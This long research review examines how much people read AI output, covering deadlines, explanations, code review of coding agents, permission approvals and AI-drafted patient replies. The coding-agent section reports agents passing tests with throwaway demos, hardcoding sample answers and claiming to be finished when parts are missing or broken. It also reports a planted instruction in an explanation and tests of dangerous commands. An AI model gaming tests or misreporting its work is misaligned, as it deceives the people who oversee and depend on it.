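The closest evidence is about ordinary text. People read only slightly faster when Bai and colleagues gave them 30 seconds with a text instead of 90. At the speeds reported, they would have covered about 96 words in 30 seconds and 249 in 90. With 30 seconds, they also went back to earlier words about half as often. People can't speed up enough to make up for a tight deadline, so they have to leave something out.

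When the readers had a third of the time, their free recall score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, so they kept about 85% of it. The stopping formula would predict this if the first seconds of reading bring the most benefit. Unlike these readers, a chatbot user with a deadline can also close the reply, paste it unread or ask for a shorter one.

Older research on searching for information suggests the same. In the 2020 experiment *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered clinical questions before and after using a search engine for medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65% under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% under high time pressure. The scores don't show whether people who were rushed read fewer articles or read them less carefully. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*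 reviews eye-tracking research on risky choices, which suggests that people under time pressure look sooner at key information about gains and losses and stop searching earlier.

Researchers have measured how long people spend on AI-generated answers and explanations, but without a deadline. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a chatbot's response, or 55 seconds if it had first asked them clarifying questions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then chose again. The second choice took four times as long with a written explanation as without one. It took about half as long when the suggestion agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

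Adding a timer to that last experiment would help show whether people under a deadline skip the explanations or do everything faster. If they skipped the explanations, their second choices would take about as long with an explanation as without one. If they did everything faster, second choices with a written explanation would still take about four times as long as those without one.

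## Do people read more when the task is harder?

Under the stopping formula, a harder task could make people read more or less, because it makes help more valuable but leaves less attention for reading it. A task can be harder because it takes more work, as a longer maze does, or because it leaves more doubt about the answer, as an ambiguous X-ray does. The help text can also be hard to use. Higher stakes are different, because a mistake can have worse consequences without the task getting harder. Researchers have varied all of these but, as with deadlines, have seldom measured how much people read.

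### Mazes of three sizes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot studies (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, a coloured line along the proposed route, which crossed a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

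The first study had 340 participants. Half of them worked on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 cells, and the other half on mazes of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the differences between groups from a statistical model, apparently as log-odds. Converted to odds, the effect of adding the line was:

| Maze | Odds of following a wrong suggestion, relative to no explanation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
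| 10 by 10 | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| 25 by 25 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| 50 by 50 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |

On the largest mazes, someone who would have followed half of the wrong suggestions without the line would follow about 15% of them with it. The line made no clear difference on the two smaller sizes.

The researchers conclude that explanations help when the task is hard. The result for the largest mazes supports this, but the result for the smallest ones is little evidence either way, because people rarely followed wrong suggestions there even without an explanation. The odds of following one were about one-fiftieth of those on the medium mazes, so if people followed half of the wrong suggestions on medium mazes, they would have followed only about 2% on small ones. An explanation could hardly lower that, and the range for the effect on small mazes is wide enough to include the effect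 found on the large ones.

### Explanations that are harder to use

The second study changed the difficulty of the explanation. A new group of 170 people saw the route as written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right"), one word per step. The researchers compared them with the people who had seen the line in the first study. On both medium and large mazes, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the directions as with the line. The directions were no better than having no explanation at any maze size.

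In the third study, 31 more people worked on the largest mazes with explanations that made errors easier to spot. For 16 of them, the line stopped when it reached a wall, which was not clearly better than the ordinary line. For the other 15, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and they followed none of the wrong suggestions. Each person saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of following them could still be several percent. The blue line is also unrealistic, since a system that could detect where its route crossed a wall could choose another route.

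These results are hard to apply to chatbots. The line lay on top of the maze, so anyone who looked at the maze saw it, whereas people usually have to read a chatbot's explanation separately. The written directions are closer to a chatbot's text, but a list of turns is an unusually laborious way to describe a route. The study also can't show whether people ignored the directions or tried to trace them and gave up.

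### The cost-benefit argument

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. Someone with a suggested exit can accept it, solve the maze alone or use the explanation to check the suggestion. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if checking with it takes much less effort than solving the maze. The line made checking a large maze much easier, but the written directions did not, and a small maze was easy to solve without either. In Kuhle's model, the line would lower *c*, the effort of checking.

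The argument might also explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In one of them, people answered questions about a passage with help from an AI system, and reading its explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and that they may need to build some.

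The argument's weakness is that it can be made to fit almost any result afterwards. If an explanation doesn't reduce overreliance, it may have been too hard to use, or the task may have been too easy. To avoid this, researchers need to measure an explanation's value separately from its effect on overreliance.

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations by having 76 participants choose repeatedly between a bare suggestion with 100 credits and a suggestion plus an explanation with fewer credits. The offer changed after each choice until they valued the two options about equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation drawn as a line on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. They wanted explanations more when the task was harder and when the explanation was easier to use. This suggests that people would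 also look at explanations more on harder tasks, though the researchers did not record where anyone looked.

### Rewards and stakes

In the fourth study, 114 people worked on the largest mazes and earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher reward cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 60%.

The extra care may not have gone into reading. The reported effect combines the participants who saw the line with the half who had no explanation, and that half could avoid errors only by working on the maze itself.

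*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports how a bonus affected the time people took to check facts with different forms of AI help, such as search results, evidence and a confidence rating. The bonus seemed to slow people down by about the same number of seconds whatever form the help took. If they had spent the extra time reading the help more thoroughly, the delay should have been longer when there was more to read. They may instead have spent it thinking about the claim.

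Higher stakes don't always reduce overreliance. In the *Raising the Stakes* experiment mentioned earlier, people with more at stake deliberated longer but followed more wrong advice. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone who carefully traces a route through a maze will find any wall blocking it. In tasks without such a check, longer deliberation may give people more time to be persuaded.

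### Hard to work out or hard to decide

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite of the maze result. They gave 200 people short biographies and asked them to choose each person's profession from five options, including surgeon and physician. An AI system's guess appeared above each biography. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the guess.

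The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a biography when they had no AI help. On easy biographies, people with highlights followed fewer wrong guesses than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights followed slightly more wrong guesses.

The evidence for this reversal is modest. It comes from only 14 biographies, and the reversal was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.039). The share of correct answers followed a similar pattern, but that result was not significant (*p* = 0.118).

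The two experiments are compatible because they made the task harder in different ways. A large maze takes more work than a small one but still has one clear solution, and a route through a wall is wrong in a maze of any size. A hard biography takes about as much work as an easy one, but more than one answer seems plausible. Highlighting a word such as "hospital" can't settle whether someone is a surgeon or a physician. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the answer have nothing to check the AI's guess against.

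A chatbot's explanation may or may not help the user check its answer. If it cites a line in a contract, the user can look up that line even if the contract is very long. If it gives reasons for choosing one of two suitable job candidates, the user can read every word and still not know whether the choice is right.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants afterwards how much they had thought about the AI system's guess when it was wrong. The 91 people who answered did not report thinking about it significantly more on harder biographies. But such reports are a weak measure of attention, especially when people give them after the whole experiment.

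### Where people look on harder tasks

*Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making* (Cao and Huang, 2022) measured attention with an eye tracker. Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a grid to show how it would look from above or from below. The view from below was much harder. In practice rounds without AI help, participants filled in 49% of the squares correctly for that view, compared with 99% for the view from above.

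In the main task, which had no time limit, an AI system's suggested grid appeared once a participant had filled in four squares. The 35 people in the analysis spent 17% of their viewing time on the suggestion when the task was hard and 13% when it was easy.

Nearly all of the difference between hard and easy tasks came soon after the suggestion appeared. In the first half of the time after it appeared, people gave it 17% of their gaze on hard tasks and 9% on easy ones. In the second half, the share was 17% for both. People may have used the suggestion to work out the answers to hard tasks, but answered easy ones themselves before using it as a check.

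This is the most direct evidence here that people pay more attention to AI advice on harder tasks. Despite the extra attention, participants' final answers matched the AI's suggestion about equally often on hard and easy tasks. Among participants whose AI system made occasional small errors, answers matched less often on hard tasks.

But the suggestion was a grid of 16 squares, which people could take in at a few glances. Several paragraphs on a hard topic take much longer to read, and the reader may have to keep parts of the problem in mind while reading. A harder task could then lead people to look at the text sooner but give up on it earlier.

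### Disagreement as a reason to read

People may also read more when advice surprises them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using information such as grades and tuition debt. They chose once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, highlights on the data, a bar chart or a written explanation.

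The researchers had planned to compare how well the explanations worked, but found that participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The analysis covers 283 people and measures attention by how long they took to make the final choice.

People took about half as long (54%) to make their final choice when the system agreed with their first one. Compared with no explanation, the final choice took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with bar charts, and four times as long with a written explanation. The researchers attribute much of this to the explanations' length and complexity, since text takes longer to read than highlights. The fourfold increase therefore doesn't mean that people read the text more thoroughly.

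People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over the second. The researchers reported a 26% increase for each doubling of the time spent on the first choice, but this seems to be a mistake. Their coefficient implies about 18% if they used natural logarithms for the first-choice time, as they evidently did for the second. They suggest that people study the advice longer when they are unsure, which would mean that harder cases lead to more reading. Some people are also slower than others, although the analysis partly allows for this. Once the analysis accounted for first-choice time and agreement, the 15 cases differed little. A typical case differed from the average by about 9%, compared with about 50% for a typical person.

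In one of the explanations, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown it, 87% did not comply. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the system agreed with them. Some people may also have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The test shows how little people read when they have almost no reason to, but not how many would have missed the instruction if the system had disagreed with them.

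It is often sensible for people to skip the explanation when the system agrees with their first choice. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the system was right about 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time. This calculation is not in the paper, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. If people made every error that the system made, the figure would be only 71%.

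People who read closely only when a text disagrees with what they believe can miss errors that they share with the text. If a club secretary believes that a trip is on Saturday when it is on Sunday, and types Saturday into the chatbot, the announcement will probably repeat her mistake. The date won't surprise her, so she has no reason to check it. The match isn't evidence that she is right, because the chatbot got the date from her.

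Disagreement also works only if people notice it. In *Is That Clear?*, some of the chatbot's responses broke a requirement the user had set. Among users who had first answered clarifying questions, review time did not differ significantly between types of response. Trust may make people less likely to check at all. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis with 18 participants, used eye tracking to study people following partly wrong instructions from a language model. Participants who trusted the model more checked less and followed more of the wrong instructions.

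People who read the advice after a disagreement don't necessarily judge it well. In the student prediction task, when people disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, written explanations raised these figures to 77% and 73%, making them about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, even though written explanations took the longest.

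When a task is harder, people are more often wrong at first, so correct advice surprises them more often. But they are also less sure of their own answer, so they give it up more easily. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI system's answer. When the two answers conflicted, students switched 82% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating and 36% if they had given it the highest. They switched before they saw any explanation, so low confidence can lead people to accept an answer without reading the reasons for it.

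### Language-model explanations on hard problems

The same students then saw an explanation, either text from a language model or a heat map of the puzzle. Their confidence rose, but their accuracy did not (49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after).

Cohen and colleagues then compared separate groups of 20 people, using problems they had chosen to be difficult. On visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation were no more accurate than people who saw only an AI system's answer. On verbal logic problems from the American law school admission test, explanations written by ChatGPT-5 made a large difference:

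| Logic problems | Answer only | Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |

People with the explanation followed more good advice and corrected more bad advice, so the text seems to have helped them think through the problem. Explanations written by experts helped much less, with 55.5% of answers correct overall. The test results need some caution because the paper prints identical statistics for overall accuracy and recovery from errors, and one set is probably a copying mistake.

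The success on logic problems is a reason not to generalise from the written directions in the maze study. A reader can compare a verbal argument directly with the wording of a logic problem, but has to translate a description of a maze or a visual puzzle back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible cause of the difference between their two tasks. They can't isolate its effect, because the tasks also used different AI models and the explanations may have differed in quality.

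These experiments don't show whether people read more as problems get harder, because each used only difficult problems and none measured reading time. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* notes that research on AI explanations often overlooks task difficulty. An experiment could test this directly by giving people easy and hard versions of the same logic problems and recording how far they read.

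### Too busy to read

There is some evidence that demanding work can stop people from reading explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which clinicians said they had no time to study an AI system's explanation for each patient. They asked instead for evidence that the system had been clinically validated, so that they could decide once whether to trust it. But the obstacle was lack of time, and the clinicians might have read the explanations for difficult cases if they had been less busy.

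Overload can also make people read less of the task and more of the model's output. In the study of students reading Java programs, about a quarter relied on the chatbot's explanations instead of the code. Someone who finds the code difficult may find an explanation in plain English easier to read. A hard task could then make people read more of the model's text but leave them less able to tell whether it is right.

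## How much do programmers read of what coding agents write?

In 2022, AI coding tools mostly completed a line or a short block of code while the programmer typed. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It writes a plan, edits files, runs commands and reports its progress, and the programmer can choose how much of this to read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

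Coding agents have also changed the programmer's primary task. After accepting a suggested line, a programmer goes back to writing the program. But a programmer who has handed the program to an agent has little left to do except give instructions and check the work, or do something else while the agent runs.

### Gaze on suggested code

Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, had 21 computer science students program the game Minesweeper. Each student worked for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they spent half the time typing and half watching the partner type. An eye tracker gave usable data for 15 students. The averages are for each token, which here means a single name, number or symbol in the code:

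| Condition | Fixations per token | Viewing time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.10 | 585 ms |
| Typing, with a human partner | 2.38 | 696 ms |
| Watching the partner type | 2.33 | 664 ms |

Students spent 16% less time looking at each token with Copilot than when they typed beside a partner, and 12% less than when they watched the partner type. The second comparison is fairer, because people have to look at code as they type it.

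Al Madi suggests that students inspected the code less or relied too much on Copilot, but they also had more code to look at. After adjusting for time, the programs grew by 19 lines with Copilot and 15 when students watched a partner. If students had spread the same total viewing time over the extra lines, the time per token would have fallen by about 21%, which is more than the actual drop. The averages also seem to include code that students typed themselves during the Copilot session, so they don't isolate the generated code. Al Madi directly observed some students accepting suggestions with little or no inspection, but the paper doesn't say how many.

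### Knowing that a model wrote the code

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants, mostly students, looked for and repaired errors in Java code from Copilot. Half of the participants knew where the code came from. Of the 14 who didn't, 11 never realised that a model had written it.

People who knew the code's origin looked at the screen for longer than those who didn't (254 versus 207 seconds of fixations per task) and fixed more of the bugs (58% versus 45%). Both differences were barely statistically significant. Because everyone was told to look for errors, the experiment can't show whether knowing the origin would make people inspect code that they would otherwise accept unread.

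In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 professionals review the same four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each of these parts had the label for only some participants.

Labels made little difference to how long people looked at very short passages. On a complex 25-line passage, reviewers looked about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it was labelled. The length of their eye jumps didn't change, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Jump length is a rough measure of thoroughness, since someone who reads a passage twice in the same way makes jumps of the same length both times. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced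 the code. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, some of them to check the code against it, which may account for some of the extra time.

The reviewers looked longer at code they thought a model had written, but Al Madi's students looked at each piece of code for less time when they had Copilot. The tasks may explain the difference. The reviewers only had to read, so *w* in the stopping formula was close to zero, while the students had a game to write.

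### Four engineers and an agent

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline, an agent that proposes a plan and carries it out once the user agrees. The engineers came from a large software company in the Philippines and had from less than a year to more than ten years of experience. They asked Cline for a script that would search a folder for the Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet, copy values between columns and put the data into a new workbook.

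Three of the four engineers carefully read the plan and the conversation about it, and the other skimmed. Two looked away from the laptop while Cline worked, until it produced results or asked a question. One engineer said of the output, "I'm not reading all of that". They then judged the work mainly by the Excel file and left the code alone once the file was right. The engineer who found inconsistencies in the output gave Cline clearer instructions until the result was correct.

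Afterwards, with the code out of sight, none of the four could say how many functions (named blocks of code that each do a particular job) the script had. Two understood what the first function did.

A study of four people can establish very little. Even if half of all engineers could have answered the question about functions, about 6% of random groups of four would include nobody who could. The question is also a harsh test, because someone can understand a script without counting its functions. The researchers judged attention by watching the engineers, without an eye tracker. The engineers also had no need to maintain the script, and checking the result may be enough for a script that someone will use once.

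### Running the code instead of reading it

Catalan and colleagues suggest that the engineers chose the easiest check that would confirm success, and would look further only if that check failed. Opening an Excel file takes much less effort than reading the code that made it.

Running an agent's code without reading it can be sensible. Suppose an agent writes 100 scripts, 20 of them wrong, and running them exposes 16 of the 20. Of the 84 scripts that seem to work, four are still wrong. If reading a script takes half an hour and catches half of the remaining errors, reading all 84 takes 42 hours and finds two errors. That is worthwhile only if a missed error would cause more than 21 hours of work.

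Running the code catches some errors much more easily than others. Suppose the Excel script copies column D when it should copy column C. Anyone who compares the new workbook with the old one can see that the figures are wrong. Now suppose it copies the right column but always stops at row 100. If the workbook has 40 rows during the test, the result looks perfect. A few months later the workbook has 150 rows, and the script leaves out the last 50 without an error message. Someone reading the code might notice the 100-row limit. A test with a longer workbook would also expose the error, but only someone who had thought of the problem would be likely to run one.

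Models do write code that works only on the example. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the program had to find the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers. Copilot had written the sample answer directly into the code, so a programmer who ran only the sample could easily think the program worked. *Building to the Test* (2026) found a larger version of the problem. Agents that could use the tests for grading their work passed those tests with a throwaway demo and left the software library they were supposed to build unused or missing.

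Agents often write the tests too. The experienced developers in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) decide what evidence they want and tell the agent to produce it. One of them, Steinberger, recommends asking for tests after each new feature or fix, but warns that AI is generally bad at writing good ones. If an agent misunderstands the request, its tests may repeat the misunderstanding, and the incorrect code will then pass them.

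Programmers also sometimes check an agent's plan instead of its code, much as some students in the reaction-time study checked a description. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Checking a plan is much quicker than checking a program, but it can't show where the agent departed from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use agents, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

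Many developers say they read the code. In the same survey, 56% inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, while 38% relied on automated tests, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

### Approving an agent's actions

Reading the code doesn't reveal everything an agent has done, because an agent can delete data or read passwords without leaving a trace in the finished program. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act.

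Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. This resembles the behavior of the four engineers, who paid most attention to the plan. But a high approval rate doesn't show that people aren't reading. If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully should approve 97%.

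Testing whether people notice a dangerous command is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support a new feature that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, which it reports blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over time, since people who approve requests without reading them get through more of them. Still, even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

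In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so many users now have far fewer permission requests to read. Users had already chosen to start a quarter of interactive sessions with these requests switched off.

People who review code carefully don't necessarily review these requests as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents, and the difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems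 and approve more requests.

Users also skip these approvals more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of the experienced users may have wanted this from the start but taken time to change the default setting. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. Some said they had become less cautious, while others said checking took more of their time.

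### Screen recordings of developers at work

Developers' reports of how much they read can be compared with their behavior on screen. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had saved them time.

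The researchers labelled what developers were doing in a sample of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. In 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Yet 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code.

Both figures could be right. Nine per cent of an hour is about five and a half minutes. The reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment looked at the 25-line passage for about 25 seconds without a label and 40 seconds with one. At that pace, developers who spent none of the time cleaning up could look over some 200 to 330 lines. That may have been enough for the tools of early 2025, but an agent can now write that much code in a few minutes, so the 9% is a poor guide to how much of an agent's work people read today.

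### Reviews of agents' changes

Developers often have another chance to catch errors before a change to a software project takes effect. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, they propose a change by submitting a pull request, which others can review before anyone adds the change to the project.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. But people's pull requests often have none either. For projects with both kinds, the counts in the paper give these shares of all pull requests:

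| Recorded review | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By people and AI | 24% | 14% |
| By people only | 6% | 17% |

People therefore took part in reviewing almost the same share of agents' changes (30%) as of other people's (31%). But 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% on changes written by people.

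Someone may have read the code even if no review was recorded. The developer who gave the agent the task may have read the result before submitting it, and people can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment. Someone can also write "looks good" after barely reading the change.

Other records suggest that people sometimes review AI-written code more than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments.

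How quickly projects accept agents' changes and how many comments reviewers leave are both poor measures of how closely people read. Projects may accept changes quickly just because the changes are simple. More comments may mean that reviewers read more closely, found more errors or had more help from AI. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' changes.

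Reviewers also use AI to decide what to read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Some reviewers may therefore mainly read one model's description of code that another model wrote.

### Can leaving output unread be good supervision?

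Supervisors don't read everything their staff write, and it may be unreasonable to expect someone supervising an agent to read everything it writes. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes developers who hand over a clearly defined task and mostly leave the agent alone, but stay close enough to interrupt it. They rely on evidence the agent can supply, such as test results and screenshots. The stopping formula also supports skipping most of an agent's log if reading it brings little benefit.

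In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work before Claude stops, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, even though they approve fewer of its actions individually.

But interruptions could rise without people watching the agent more closely. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than spotting a mistake. In Anthropic's analysis, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

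In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said that they watched an agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The developers surveyed seemed to read selectively, taking somewhat more care with actions they knew were riskier. About 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connections to other tools. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful than others about destructive commands, sensitive data and changes to live systems.

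However, developers who gave agents more freedom generally approved more requests without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. If developers were leaving only routine output unread, those working on these systems should have been more careful.

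People also have to notice a problem before they can step in. Someone glancing at a log may see that an agent is editing the wrong file, but a glance would not reveal that the Excel script stops at row 100. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. People may also become complacent, since agents are useful partly because they free people to do other things.

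An experiment could compare developers who read most of an agent's output with developers who step in only when something seems wrong. Researchers would plant some errors visible in the log and others visible only in the code. If the developers who skip routine output caught as many errors of each kind as those who read most of it, their approach could be called skilled. If they caught only the errors visible in the log, they would still need a better test or someone to read the code.

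## When do people use or send text that they have not read?

A programmer who hasn't read an agent's code can at least test it by running it. With a letter to a patient, a legal brief or an essay, someone has to read the text to find out whether it is right, and a sender who doesn't read it leaves that work to the recipient.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals and courts, which keep records of what people send. These records are much better at showing whether someone changed a draft than whether they read it.

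### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals' record systems now draft replies to patients' messages, and doctors can edit, send or ignore the drafts. Researchers can directly test whether doctors read the drafts by planting errors in them and counting how many of the errors remain in the replies that doctors send. They can do a rougher version of this test with errors that the model makes by itself.

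In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o directly, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. The surgeons who could edit directly left 110 of the 144 drafts (76%) unchanged.

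The surgeons probably read many of the unedited drafts. Based on the reported averages, these drafts were about 60 words long and took the surgeons 21 seconds each, while an average reader needs about 15 seconds to read 60 words. This calculation is not in the paper. Times varied widely, so the surgeons may still have only glanced at some drafts.

The surgeons also described leaving in advice that they had read and disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's recommendation of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Counting unchanged drafts would not distinguish this surgeon from one who had not read the draft.

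The surgeons did catch at least one serious error. One draft contained the false statement that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and both surgeons who received it removed the statement. Other surgeons later rated the answers without knowing which were based on drafts. They judged the draft-based answers more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Leaving most of the drafts alone was therefore not a bad policy in this experiment, although no real patients were waiting for the answers.

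In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a model's draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft deleted the false description, and the least experienced one left it in. We can't estimate a rate from one error, and that doctor may have read the description and believed it.

Planted errors have had much larger effects on doctors' judgement of images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A suggested rating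 takes almost no time to read, so these radiologists were deferring to the system rather than skipping its text.

Reading a draft is worthwhile even if errors are fairly rare. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports a test of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on 100 simulated cancer patients. Of its replies, 58% were safe and usable without edits, and 7.7% would have posed a safety risk if sent unedited. At 25 seconds per draft, a doctor would have to read for about five and a half minutes to find each unsafe reply, or eleven minutes if she missed half of them. That is a short time to spend to avoid sending a cancer patient a dangerous reply. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but the error rate would have to fall very far before reading was no longer worth the time.

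### Drafts that nobody uses

In ordinary hospital work, doctors have mostly not used AI-drafted replies to patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford. According to Physician's Weekly, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average, and the time they spent reading and writing didn't change.

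*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found almost the same rate, 19.4%, among 75 health professionals in New York. Better prompts had raised it from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, although 80% of messages were never answered. The 19.4% is probably a share of replies sent, because otherwise nearly every reply would have used a draft. In that case, staff used about four of every hundred drafts. Turnaround was 6.76% shorter, but it includes the time a message spends waiting, so this doesn't show that staff worked less.

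At the University of California San Diego, drafts seem to have added reading. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, analysed 10,679 replies by 122 doctors, 52 of whom had volunteered to receive drafts. The drafts were associated with these changes:

| Measure | Estimated change | 95% range |
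|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time spent writing the reply | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

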